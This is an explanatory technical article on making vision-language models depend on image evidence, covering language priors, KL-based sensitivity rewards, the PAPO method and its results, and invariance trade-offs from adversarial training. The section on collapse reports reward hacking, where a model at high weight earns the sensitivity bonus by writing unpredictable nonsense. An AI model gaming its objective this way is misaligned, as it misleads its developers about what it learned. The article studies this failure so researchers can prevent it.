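# Training models to depend on the evidence: objectives that reward sensitivity to masked inputs and stability under harmless changes

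## Why a correct answer does not show that the evidence was used

Visual question answering is a machine learning task in which a program answers an ordinary-language question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced the open-ended form of the task and collected about 760,000 questions for it. Today the programs are mostly vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. These models often answer correctly without using the image, because the question alone makes one answer likely.

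Several kinds of training aim to prevent models from answering without using the evidence. The most direct adds a term to the training objective that rewards a model for changing its output when the relevant evidence is hidden. Often a second term penalises changes in output when the alteration to the input should not matter. The same idea applies whether the evidence is an image or a passage of text.

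### Four chairs

Two models are shown a photograph of a room with four chairs and asked, "How many chairs?" Each gives the answer "four" a probability of 0.9. Blanking out the part of the photograph that shows the chairs produces a "masked input". On this input, the first model's probability for "four" drops to 0.3, while the second model's drops only to 0.85.

The first model's answer is grounded, meaning that it depends on the evidence that makes it correct. With the chairs hidden, that model still gives "four" a fair probability, as it should, because four is a common number of chairs. The second model's answer hardly depends on the photograph, yet the two models are equally accurate. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a high score mixes answers taken from the image with answers the model already had from the question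 text.

The second model relies on a language prior, meaning the answer that the wording of a question makes likely without the image. These priors were strong in the 2015 dataset. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "2" was correct for 39% of the questions beginning "How many", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. The second figure is high because people wrote the questions while looking at the image and tended to ask about things that were in it, such as a clock tower.

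On "how many" questions, the question-only model of Agrawal and colleagues scored 43.78, and adding image features lowered the score to 40.33. People scored 30.45 when they saw only the question and 86.32 when they also saw the image. The question-only model therefore outscored people who also saw only the question, presumably because it had learned how often each number was the answer in this dataset.

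A language prior is one kind of shortcut, a pattern that yields correct answers in training without the evidence the task should require. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but badly on data that differ systematically. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify them by position. Shape would have worked too, and so would the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. An ordinary test set has the same regularities, so all three rules get full marks on it, and only people's expectations make shape the intended rule.

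Newer models still have this problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images. One image shows a familiar object with its usual number of parts, and the other shows it with a different number, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count for the object. Counting a normal rabbit's ears gives the same answer as recalling how many ears rabbits have, so the 91.6% is not evidence that the models counted.

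In that study, replacing the name in the question ("parrot" with "animal") had almost no effect, so the bias came from recognising the animal in the image and had little to do with the wording. Such a model does depend on the image, and blanking the whole image could change its output a good deal even though the model isn't counting.

In a blind test, the evaluator removes the image or replaces it with a blank. How much accuracy models keep depends heavily on the questions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the image. On questions that Singla and colleagues generated to require the image, six open models fell to 1–9%.

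### Measuring the change

Training on the difference between the two chair models requires a number for it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, zero only when they are equal. For distributions P and Q over the possible answers *a*:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Let P be a model's distribution with the image and Q its distribution with the chairs masked, and treat every answer other than "four" as a single outcome. Then:

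- Grounded model: 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.989 − 0.195 ≈ 0.79 nats
- Shortcut model: 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.85) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.15) = 0.051 − 0.041 ≈ 0.01 nats

(The nat is the unit used with the natural logarithm.) The accuracy is the same, but the divergence is about seventy times larger. Grouping the other answers together can lower the divergence but not raise it, so 0.79 is a lower bound for the grounded model.

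KL divergence takes no account of correctness. A third model might give "four" a probability of 0.3 with the image and 0.9 without it. Its divergence would be 1.03 nats, higher than the grounded model's, although the image made the correct answer less likely. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that is negative in such cases. It takes the log-odds of the correct answer, ln(p/(1−p)), with the image and subtracts the log-odds without it. The result is about 3.04 for the grounded model, 0.46 for the shortcut model and −3.04 for the third model. Unlike KL divergence, this measure requires knowing the correct answer.

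Entropy measures how spread out, and so how uncertain, a single distribution is: H(P) = −Σ P(a) · ln P(a). With two outcomes, it ranges from 0 nats when one is certain to 0.69 nats when both are equally likely. Masking the chairs raises the grounded model's entropy from 0.33 to 0.61 nats, but raises the shortcut model's only to 0.42 nats.

According to Goyal and colleagues, a dataset needs high entropy in the answer given the question if the image is to matter. Balancing the answers overall, say half "yes" and half "no", is not enough. Questions starting "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, an entropy of about 0.10 nats, and balancing the rest of the dataset does not change that.

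### What the reward checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, is a late stage of training in which a rule checks the final answer and that check is the reward. Much of the work on vision-language models uses an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For the chairs question it runs like this:

1. The model produces a group of responses to the same image and question, each with some reasoning and a final answer. Say there are ten.
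2. A rule compares each final answer with the answer key and gives 1 for "four" and 0 for anything else. Suppose nine are right.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward (0.9) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.3). The result is the response's advantage: +0.33 for each correct response and −3 for the wrong one.
4. An update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%.

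*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others". GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. That penalty is a KL divergence, like the one in the chairs calculation, but it compares two models on the same input rather than one model on two inputs.

*DAPO* (2025) presents a modified GRPO that appears in many of the same experiments. It drops the penalty for drift. It also discards groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, because all their advantages are zero and they contribute nothing to the update. At a success rate of 0.9, this removes about 35% of groups of ten. It also raises the upper clipping limit to 28%. Under the old limit, a token with probability 0.01 could rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 was in effect unrestricted.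 This contributed to entropy collapse, in which the responses in a group become nearly identical early in training. The remaining changes concern long responses. Every token gets equal weight in the update, and responses that exceed a length limit gradually lose reward. Together, the changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50 points.

The model receives the image as input, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the answer key. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) defines the reward for image-question pairs this way and notes that all responses that pass get the same amount. With nine right answers in ten, both chair models therefore receive an advantage of +0.33 for each right answer and −3 for the wrong one. *ASTERISM* (2026) adds that every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a phrase that reports a chair's position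 gets the same advantage as filler. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, attribute their models' perception errors to this lack of incentive. Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for changes in the model's output when the image is masked.

RLVR may still teach a model to use images, but the pressure to do so depends on the training data. If 85% of the training photographs show four chairs, the other 15% supply nearly all the pressure to count, because the shortcut model answers "four" on a photograph with three chairs and earns nothing. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got large gains in finding objects from unmodified GRPO by building questions that nobody could answer from the wording. On an ordinary geometry dataset, though, their models improved even when gray canvases replaced the training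 images. They conclude that including an image in the prompt does not mean the learning signal depends on it.

### Two demands on the output

If the reward doesn't refer to the evidence, another part of the objective must, and the natural candidate is how the output responds when the input changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines two kinds of alteration using an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer. An alteration is semantic if it changes the oracle's answer and a nuisance if it doesn't. If the question is how many chairs are in a room, removing a chair is semantic and dimming the light a little is a nuisance. Image classifiers err both by changing their answers after nuisance alterations and by keeping them after semantic ones. As an example of the second error, the researchers built images with plainly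 different content for which a classifier returned identical probabilities over all 1,000 of its categories. Masking fits these definitions a little awkwardly, because if the chairs were hidden, an oracle would decline to answer rather than give another number.

A model that uses the evidence should therefore show both sensitivity and invariance. Sensitivity means that the output changes when relevant evidence is removed, and a sensitivity term in the training objective rewards that change. Invariance means that the output stays the same when an irrelevant detail is altered, and an invariance term penalises the model if the output changes anyway. The table extends the chairs example with a slightly dimmed photograph and a model that reacts to every change.

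| Model | "four", original | "four", chairs masked | "four", dimmed | KL after masking | KL after dimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| Shortcut | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Reacts to everything | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The model that reacts to everything scores as well as the grounded model if we measure only sensitivity, even though a change of lighting is enough to make it stop giving the right answer. If we measure only invariance, the shortcut model scores higher than the grounded one, and a model that ignored its input completely would get a perfect score.

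Sensitivity to masked evidence and stability under harmless changes can conflict. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences which stop a classifier from reacting to small meaningless changes also made it worse at detecting small changes that alter the true label. It is also not obvious which requirement should apply to a given image. Tang, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIVA-RL* that an answer may survive an alteration because the altered part was irrelevant, because the same evidence appears elsewhere in the image, or because the model was relying on a language prior. A large drop is ambiguous too, since it may be a reaction to artefacts of the alteration. For example, a model could learn to detect blanked patches and become less confident whenever it finds them. Its row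 in the table would match the grounded model's even if it had not counted the chairs.

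## Rewarding a change in the output when the image is masked

Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO) builds the comparison between the two chair models into the training objective. The model earns the usual GRPO reward for a correct final answer, plus a further reward when masking part of the image makes its response less likely. Wang and colleagues designed the method to extend either GRPO or DAPO. It needs no labels beyond the answer key and no second model to judge the responses.

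### From a masked photograph to a training signal

For the photograph of the four chairs, a training step runs as follows:

1. The model receives the whole photograph and the question and writes a group of responses (five in these experiments), each with some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A rule checks the answers, and GRPO works out the advantages as usual.
3. The program divides the photograph into patches 14 pixels square and blackens each with a probability of 0.6, independently of the rest.
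4. The model processes the same five responses again, with the masked photograph in place of the original. It generates no new text. This pass yields only the probability that the model would have given to each token.
5. The program divides each response's probability with the whole photograph by its probability with the masked one.

Since the words are identical in both passes, any difference in probability comes from the image. If the model generated new responses to the masked image, random sampling would also make them differ from the originals.

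A random mask of this kind rarely hides an object completely. If a chair covers ten patches, the chance that all ten go black is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that all ten stay visible is about 0.01%. The model usually sees fragments of chairs, so a real mask may lower the probability of "four" by less than in the example.

The ratio in step 5 is

r = π(o | q, I) / π(o | q, Iₘ)

where π is the probability that the model assigns, o the response, q the question, I the image and Iₘ the masked image. For the one-word response "four", the grounded model has a ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3 and the shortcut model a ratio of 0.9/0.85 ≈ 1.06. PAPO turns these ratios into an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's output with the whole image and its output with the masked one, and then adds that estimate to the GRPO objective. Training maximises the whole expression:

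J(θ) = E[ 1/G · Σᵢ 1/|oᵢ| · Σₜ { min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) · A) − β · KL(π ‖ π′) + γ · KL(π ‖ πₘ) − η₁ · H(π) − η₂ · H(πₘ) } ]

- G is the number of responses in the group and |oᵢ| the number of tokens in response i. The sums average over both.
- A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the response was sampled. The clipping limits ε₁ and ε₂ are 0.2 and 0.3 in the GRPO runs.
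- KL(π ‖ π′) is GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy π′, with weight β = 0.01.
- KL(π ‖ πₘ) is the sensitivity term. Here πₘ is the same model given the masked image, and the weight γ is 0.01 or 0.02 in the main runs.
- H(π) and H(πₘ) are the entropies of the output with the whole image and with the masked one. Their weights are between 0.03 and 0.05 where the researchers use them, and zero in the smaller GRPO runs.

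The DAPO version adds the same three terms to DAPO's objective, which has no penalty for drift.

The advantage multiplies only the first part of this objective. The sensitivity term therefore applies to wrong responses as well as right ones. Suppose the model misreads the photograph and answers "five", with a probability of 0.6 when it sees the whole image and 0.1 when it sees the masked one. That response has a ratio of 6, and the term rewards the model for it. If another response in the group is correct, the advantage pushes the other way. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero, and under GRPO the added terms and the drift penalty are all that is left to shape the update. (DAPO discards such groups.)

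PAPO also helps when every response is right. If the shortcut model answers "four" five times out of five, plain GRPO provides no training signal, but PAPO still trains it to depend more on the photograph.

The second pass takes about 49 seconds per training step. In total, each step takes 19% longer for the 3-billion-parameter model (428 seconds, up from 361) and 42% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model (367 seconds, up from 259), which is trained on twice as many processors.

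### The estimator

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two distributions over all possible responses, so PAPO has to estimate it from the responses that the model happened to write. The usual method comes from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Take samples x from a distribution Q, and let s = P(x)/Q(x) for some other distribution P. The average of −ln s is then KL(Q ‖ P), but single values are often negative and vary a great deal. Schulman adds s − 1, which averages to exactly zero and tends to cancel the variation:

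k = (s − 1) − ln s

This quantity is never negative, and its average still equals the true divergence. In a test where the true divergence was 0.005, it reduced the standard deviation from 20 times the true value to 1.4 times.

In PAPO, the responses come from the model with the whole image. Q is therefore the whole-image distribution, P the masked one, and the ratio should be masked over whole. Wang and colleagues print the same formula with the ratio the other way up, whole over masked. The two versions give different numbers for the grounded chair model:

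| Response | Probability, whole image | Probability, masked image | Standard form | Printed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "four" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| anything else | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.05 | 1.09 |
| weighted average | | | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The standard form averages to the KL divergence, 0.79, while the printed form averages to the chi-squared divergence minus the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, is Σ Q(a)²/P(a) − 1. Here it is 0.81/0.3 + 0.01/0.7 − 1 ≈ 1.71, so the printed form averages to about 1.71 − 0.79 = 0.92.

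For the shortcut model, the standard form gives 0.011 and the printed form 0.009, so both separate the two models clearly. The two forms give very different values when masking has a drastic effect. If the probability of "four" fell to 0.01 with the chairs masked, the standard KL divergence would be 3.8 and the printed form would give about 76.

The forms also differ in how strongly they push on each token. Differentiating the standard form shows that it pushes "four" to be more likely with the whole image and less likely with the masked one, with a strength of 1 minus the masked-over-whole ratio. That strength is 0.67 in the example and can never exceed 1. In the printed form, the strength is the whole-over-masked ratio minus 1, which is 2 in the example and has no upper limit. The standard form would be safer for a method in which this term tends to grow out of control.

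It is unclear which form produced the published results. For the DAPO version, Wang and colleagues define the ratio the same way in their appendix and refer back to the same approximation. The README of their released code, *PAPO* (2025), describes the term as a KL divergence but gives no formula for the estimator. A slip in notation is plausible, because the entropy formula beside it also has one, giving entropy as ln π without the minus sign. Taken literally, that formula would make the penalty increase the randomness of the output, but the paper says the penalty should keep entropy low.

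Even when the ratio is not inverted, two smaller approximations remain. The documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, PyTorch's implementation of Schulman's formula, states that the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution under test. But GRPO samples its responses before an update and may reuse them after the model has changed a little. The printed ratio also covers the whole response. A response of 200 tokens, each 5% more likely with the image than without, would have a ratio of about 17,000, so a workable program has to compute the term token by token. Wang and colleagues do use token-level divergences when they analyse failed runs.

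### Results

Wang and colleagues trained three open models from Alibaba's Qwen series: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen3-VL with 2 billion. Each run went twice through ViRL39K, a dataset of 38,800 questions about mathematics, science, charts and social topics, with images and short answers. They evaluated the models on eight benchmarks and reported a ninth score for a subset of one benchmark that depends more on the image. Every score is an average over eight sampled answers per question.

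The paper reports relative gains, averaged over the benchmarks, of 4.4% to 17.5% overall and up to 19.1% on the benchmarks that the researchers judged, by inspecting the questions, to depend most on the image. The table below gives the results in points of accuracy. Three of the rows come from supplementary experiments with altered baselines.

| Model and baseline | Baseline | PAPO | Gain | Gain on vision-dependent tasks |
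|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, GRPO without drift penalty | 50.18 | 53.15 | 2.97 | 3.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, DAPO | 52.40 | 55.24 | 2.84 | 3.82 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, GRPO | 46.84 | 49.30 | 2.46 | 2.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 | 2.88 | 5.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GRPO without drift penalty | 61.30 | 61.47 | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DAPO (collapsed) | 55.01 | 63.16 | 8.15 | 8.03 |
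| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DAPO with entropy penalty | 62.27 | 63.16 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The 17.5% comes from comparing PAPO with a 7B DAPO baseline that collapsed late in training. The baseline's final score of 55.01 is lower than the same model's score under plain GRPO. According to PAPO's README, all the released models come from the last training step, so if the benchmark table used those models, it measured the baseline after its collapse. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues stabilise the DAPO run with an entropy penalty of the kind that PAPO uses. The baseline then reaches 62.27, and PAPO's lead shrinks from 8.15 points to 0.89. The penalty alone therefore produced about nine-tenths of the 8.15-point gain, without any masked images. It only delayed the baseline's collapse, so even the remaining 0.89 points may somewhat overstate PAPO's advantage.

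The drift penalty similarly complicates the comparison with GRPO. Removing it from plain GRPO raises the 7B model's score from 58.78 to 61.30, nearly as large a gain as PAPO achieves with the penalty. When neither method uses the penalty, the sensitivity term adds 0.17 points. The paper reports this result as a 4.0% improvement, measured against GRPO with the penalty. The term helps the 3B model much more, adding almost three points when neither method uses the penalty.

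Most of these comparisons also change two things, because the PAPO run includes entropy penalties and the baseline doesn't. Only the comparisons for the 3B and 2B models under ordinary GRPO isolate the sensitivity term, and they show gains of 2.0 and 2.5 points. Those seem the fairest estimates of its effect on small models. Each configuration has only one score, with no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. Averaging eight answers per question reduces the noise in answering, but not this variation.

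The gains are also uneven across tasks. For the 7B model under GRPO, accuracy on a benchmark for counting objects in computer-generated scenes rises from 73.94 to 89.81, which accounts for about 60% of the total gain across all nine scores. The other eight rise by an average of 1.3 points. The large gain on counting fits the theory, since dependence on the image should matter most there, but the collapsed DAPO baseline scored 90.05 on the same benchmark without a sensitivity term, so ordinary training could also teach this skill. PAPO lowers a few scores, including one by 2.7 points for the 3B model with DAPO.

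NoisyRollout, a method by other researchers, varies what the model sees while it writes its responses, mixing in some written after it looked at moderately distorted images. With the 3B model, Wang and colleagues measured average scores of 50.61 for GRPO with NoisyRollout, 49.92 for PAPO and 51.89 for the two together. NoisyRollout alone had a higher average than PAPO alone, although it lowered four of the nine scores. The two methods seem to supply partly different benefits, since combining them gave the highest average.

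### Did perception improve?

Higher accuracy could come from better algebra rather than better perception. To find out where the errors lay, Wang and colleagues took 200 wrong responses from the 3B model after GRPO training, drawn from four benchmarks, and sorted them by hand into four kinds. Perception errors, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a triangle, made up 67%. The rest were reasoning errors, calculation errors, and final answers that contradicted the working. After PAPO training, perception errors were down 30.5%.

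A follow-up traced 60 questions on which the GRPO model had made a perception error. The PAPO model answered 41% of them correctly, still made a perception error on 24% and made another kind of error on 25%. The published figures don't account for the other 10%. The 25% makes sense, because a model that reads a diagram correctly still has to solve the problem. The 41% is harder to interpret because the researchers picked questions the GRPO model had failed. The models sample their answers with some randomness, so the GRPO model would also have got some right on a second try. Rerunning it on the same 60 questions would show how many.

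Outside the mathematics benchmarks, PAPO beats GRPO by 0.9 points on a test of reading text in images, for both the 3B and the 7B model. Attention weights are internal values that govern how much each part of the input contributes to a token. Heatmaps of these weights show more attention to the image after PAPO training and less to its empty regions. These heatmaps are illustrations, and more attention to an image doesn't establish that the answer depends on the right part of it.

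A reward for reacting to the image might also make a model react to images it should ignore. Wang and colleagues tested this by attaching an image of random noise to every question in MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam on many academic subjects. PAPO does not appear to make models easier to distract with noise. The 3B model scored 40.74 after PAPO and 39.34 after GRPO, and the 7B model scored 50.55 after PAPO and 50.76 after GRPO.

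This is a fairly easy test, though, because noise resembles nothing in the question, and a model can learn to ignore it without learning to ignore irrelevant details in a real photograph. Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change. A test with noise images might not detect the chair model that reacts to everything, and PAPO's objective does not discourage such a model.

### How much to hide, and where

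The sensitivity term depends on what the mask removes. Wang and colleagues rejected adding random noise to each pixel because objects stay recognisable even under heavy noise. Black patches remove content more reliably.

They then compared random patches with patches chosen for their importance. To choose these, they ran each image through DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and measured how much attention each patch received from the others in four of its middle layers. The program then blackened the highest-scoring 60%. One might expect this to work better, since it aims directly at the evidence. It did slightly worse. The complete scores appear on the project page, *PAPO*:

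| Model | GRPO | Important patches, 60% | Random patches, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 47.92 | 48.42 | 49.26 |
| 7B | 58.78 | 60.47 | 60.86 |

The researchers suspect that masking by importance hides whole objects, which teaches the model to attend to all objects instead of picking out the informative ones. But when they compared how widely the trained models spread their attention over the image, they found almost no difference between the two kinds of masking. On questions that only the model trained on random masks got right, the other model's errors were mostly perceptual, but this doesn't explain why it made them. The gap at 7B is also only 0.4 points, small enough that another training run could plausibly reverse it. It is safer to conclude that choosing patches by importance brought no benefit that would justify running a second vision model.

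The share of the image to hide was the next choice. With random patches, the 3B model and a weight of 0.01, the overall scores were:

| Share of patches masked | Overall | Vision-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none (GRPO) | 47.92 | 42.97 |
| 40% | 48.78 | 44.12 |
| 60% | 49.26 | 45.17 |
| 80% | 48.87 | 44.24 |
| 100% | 48.51 | 43.98 |

All four settings beat GRPO. Masking 60% of the image works best, and blacking it out completely works worst. Wang and colleagues explain that a fully black image encourages the model to attend to the image "regardless of its content". In the chairs example, a model can tell a photograph from a black rectangle without finding any chairs, so it could raise its sensitivity term by being confident only when there is a picture. If 40% of the photograph remains, the masked image still shows walls and parts of chairs, and the model has to respond to the missing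 detail to make the two outputs differ.

Partial masking only partly closes this loophole, because the model can still learn to react to the black patches themselves. Accuracy scores alone don't measure how much of the effect comes from detecting the patches.

### When the model games the term

The KL divergence between the model's outputs for the original and masked images has no upper limit, unlike an accuracy reward, which reaches its maximum when the response is correct. As a sampled token's probability given the masked image approaches zero, the logarithm of the ratio of its original-image probability to its masked-image probability grows without limit. If the weight γ on the KL term is large enough, the model can gain more reward by making the two outputs differ than by answering questions correctly.

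Runs that fail in this way produce text with little connection to the problem. The *PAPO* project page gives the example of a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 5, one leg of 2 and an unknown leg x. A model that has not collapsed answers √21. The collapsed model treats x as the hypotenuse, gets √29, and then writes a long string of typesetting commands and repeated answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rate how well responses addressed the question, and it rated the collapsed model about 18% lower than a GRPO model. The divergence between the collapsed model's two outputs also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. The researchers conclude that the model learned to exploit the term by writing highly unpredictable sequences.

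Nonsense is rewarded, probably because sensible text constrains what comes next. After "the square of the hypotenuse equals", the next words are much the same whether or not the triangle is masked, so the two distributions stay close. A string of unrelated symbols doesn't constrain the next words in this way, so the distributions can differ more.

The damage depends heavily on the weight. For the 3B model with no entropy penalty:

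| Weight γ | General tasks | Vision-dependent tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 51.89 | 42.97 | 47.92 |
| 0.005 | 52.40 | 43.73 | 48.55 |
| 0.01 | 52.53 | 45.17 | 49.26 |
| 0.02 | 53.39 | 45.57 | 49.92 |
| 0.04 | 31.24 | 38.31 | 34.38 |

Performance improves steadily as the weight increases to 0.02, the best setting the researchers tried. Doubling the weight to 0.04 lowers performance by more than 15 points, and entropy penalties did not prevent the drop.

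The highest safe weight also varies with model size and training setup. A weight of 0.02 is the best setting for the 3B model but makes the 7B model collapse unless something else restrains it. Without GRPO's penalty for drift, a weight of 0.02 can cause a collapse even with entropy penalties, and Wang and colleagues recommend 0.01. Masking the whole image makes the collapse happen sooner. Wang and colleagues did not test models above 7B, so their experiments do not establish a safe weight for using PAPO on larger models, though the trend from 3B to 7B suggests that it would be lower.

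Several measurements give early warning. The share of tokens whose probability has risen past the upper clipping limit keeps climbing, which means the updates are getting larger. Entropy rises with both the whole and the masked image, while the accuracy reward falls. Wang and colleagues also describe a drastic decrease in the sensitivity term, although a model that games the term should be increasing it. They presumably plot the term as a loss, with the sign reversed, so the drop in the curve represents a sharp increase in divergence.

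### Four attempts to stop the collapse

The rise in entropy suggested a remedy, which was to penalise entropy directly. Wang and colleagues took a 7B run that collapses, with a weight of 0.02 and no other restraint, and tried four additions to it:

| Addition | Effect on collapse | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model | prevents it | 60.42 |
| penalty on entropy with the whole image | prevents it | 61.12 |
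| penalty on entropy with the masked image | delays it | none given |
| penalty on both entropies | prevents it | 61.66 |

The penalty on both entropies, called Double Entropy Loss, did best and became part of the standard method for 7B models and for DAPO. With a weight of 0.01, the run still collapsed late in training, while weights of 0.03 and 0.05 gave average scores of 61.09 and 61.66, compared with 58.78 for plain GRPO. An average over benchmarks can hide a collapse. The 0.01 run still averaged 59.35, above GRPO, because it scored 92.50 on counting, even though it fell below GRPO on most other benchmarks.

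The evidence that the second entropy penalty contributes anything is weak. Its advantage over penalising only the whole-image entropy is half a point. According to the notes in *PAPO*, the released code by default doesn't recompute the masked-image probabilities when it updates the model, because recomputing them made no significant difference to performance. Without recomputation, those probabilities have no direct influence on the gradient, so a penalty computed from them can't change what the model learns. If the published runs used this default, the half point is probably variation between runs, and the benefit came from the whole-image entropy penalty.

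Low entropy on the masked image may also be the wrong goal. The grounded chair model becomes less certain when the chairs disappear, as it should. A second model might instead switch from a confident "four" to a confident "two" whenever it sees black patches, with probabilities of 0.05 for "four" and 0.95 for "two". It has invented an answer, yet it scores better on both parts of the objective. Its KL divergence is 2.38 nats against the grounded model's 0.79, and its masked-image entropy is 0.20 against 0.61. With a weight of 0.02 on the divergence and 0.05 on each entropy, the terms add up to +0.02 for the second model and −0.03 for the grounded one.

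The documentation for Hugging Face's *PAPO Trainer*, a separate implementation in a widely used library, says the penalty should make predictions confident with the original image and uncertain with the masked one. This agrees better with how a grounded model should behave, but it contradicts the published method, in which rising entropy on the masked image is a symptom of collapse. The library also has different defaults. It masks 30% of the image and gives the sensitivity term a weight of 0.1, which is 2.5 times the weight that wrecked the 3B model. The lighter mask makes the term smaller, which may offset some of the increase in weight. Either way, results from the library do not test PAPO as published.

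All four remedies leave the sensitivity term unbounded and rely on another penalty to limit it. Later methods change the term itself, for example by capping it with a margin, restricting it to selected tokens, or, as in *CPPO* (2026), replacing it with a bounded contrastive loss.

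## Adding a demand for stability under harmless changes

PAPO gives the same reward to a model that reacts to any change in the image as to one that relies on the relevant evidence, because its training never includes a harmless change, such as dimming the photograph. Two methods from 2026, DVRP and CPPO, add a change that shouldn't affect the answer and train the model to keep its output the same.

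The idea of training a model for both sensitivity and stability is older than vision-language models. It comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. Researchers there began by training classifiers to be stable, and the classifiers stopped responding to changes that mattered.

### What happened when researchers trained only for stability

The best-known adversarial examples are photographs with an added pattern of noise, too faint for people to see, that makes a classifier change its answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, which produces such images during training and teaches the classifier to give them the original label. This amounts to an invariance term covering every change below a certain size.

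Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to the opposite fault. They used an invertible network to build their images with identical probabilities. Such a network keeps all the information in an image, so it can run backwards. Only some of its final numbers, one per category, determine the classification. The researchers combined those numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it the first image's probabilities. They also searched for such pictures by optimisation on an ordinary network and found the same weakness.

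They blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, which rewards only a high probability for the correct label. Once a few features are enough to get the label right, the loss gives the model no incentive to use the others. RLVR's reward has a similar limitation.

Adversarial training makes the fault worse, as Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr and colleagues then worked out why. Adversarial training needs a measure of how large an alteration is, such as the biggest change to any single pixel. Take a handwritten 3, and let ε* be the size of the smallest alteration that makes people read it as another digit. Some harmless alterations are larger than ε*, because shifting the whole digit slightly changes many pixels a lot, while a few well-placed pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. No training limit then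 works:

- If the limit is ε* or less, the classifier may still change its answer after the larger harmless alterations.
- If the limit is above ε*, training teaches the classifier to keep answering "3" when the digit has become a 5.

A better measure of distance would solve this, but it would have to put each image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different one. With such a measure, you could classify images perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example, so finding it is as hard as solving the original task.

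The experiments used handwritten digits and 40 human judges. One classifier was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits that the researchers altered within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the judges on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, agreement was 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's labels stay stable, and many of the altered images no longer looked like the original digits to the judges.

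Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced the problem without removing it. Later work had more success by training on both kinds of alteration. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, studied language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing words with synonyms should leave the decision alone, while replacing a word with its antonym should usually change it. Training only on synonyms made the models more vulnerable to antonyms. The researchers then added a loss that pulls the model's internal representation of the synonym version towards the original and pushes the antonym version away until it reaches a set distance. For the model BERT, the percentages were:

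| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| stable under synonyms | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| both demands | 84.0 | 26.7 | 35.5 |

Compared with ordinary training, the two-sided loss improves both kinds of robustness without reducing accuracy. It protects less against synonyms than one-sided training does, so a trade-off between the two kinds remains.

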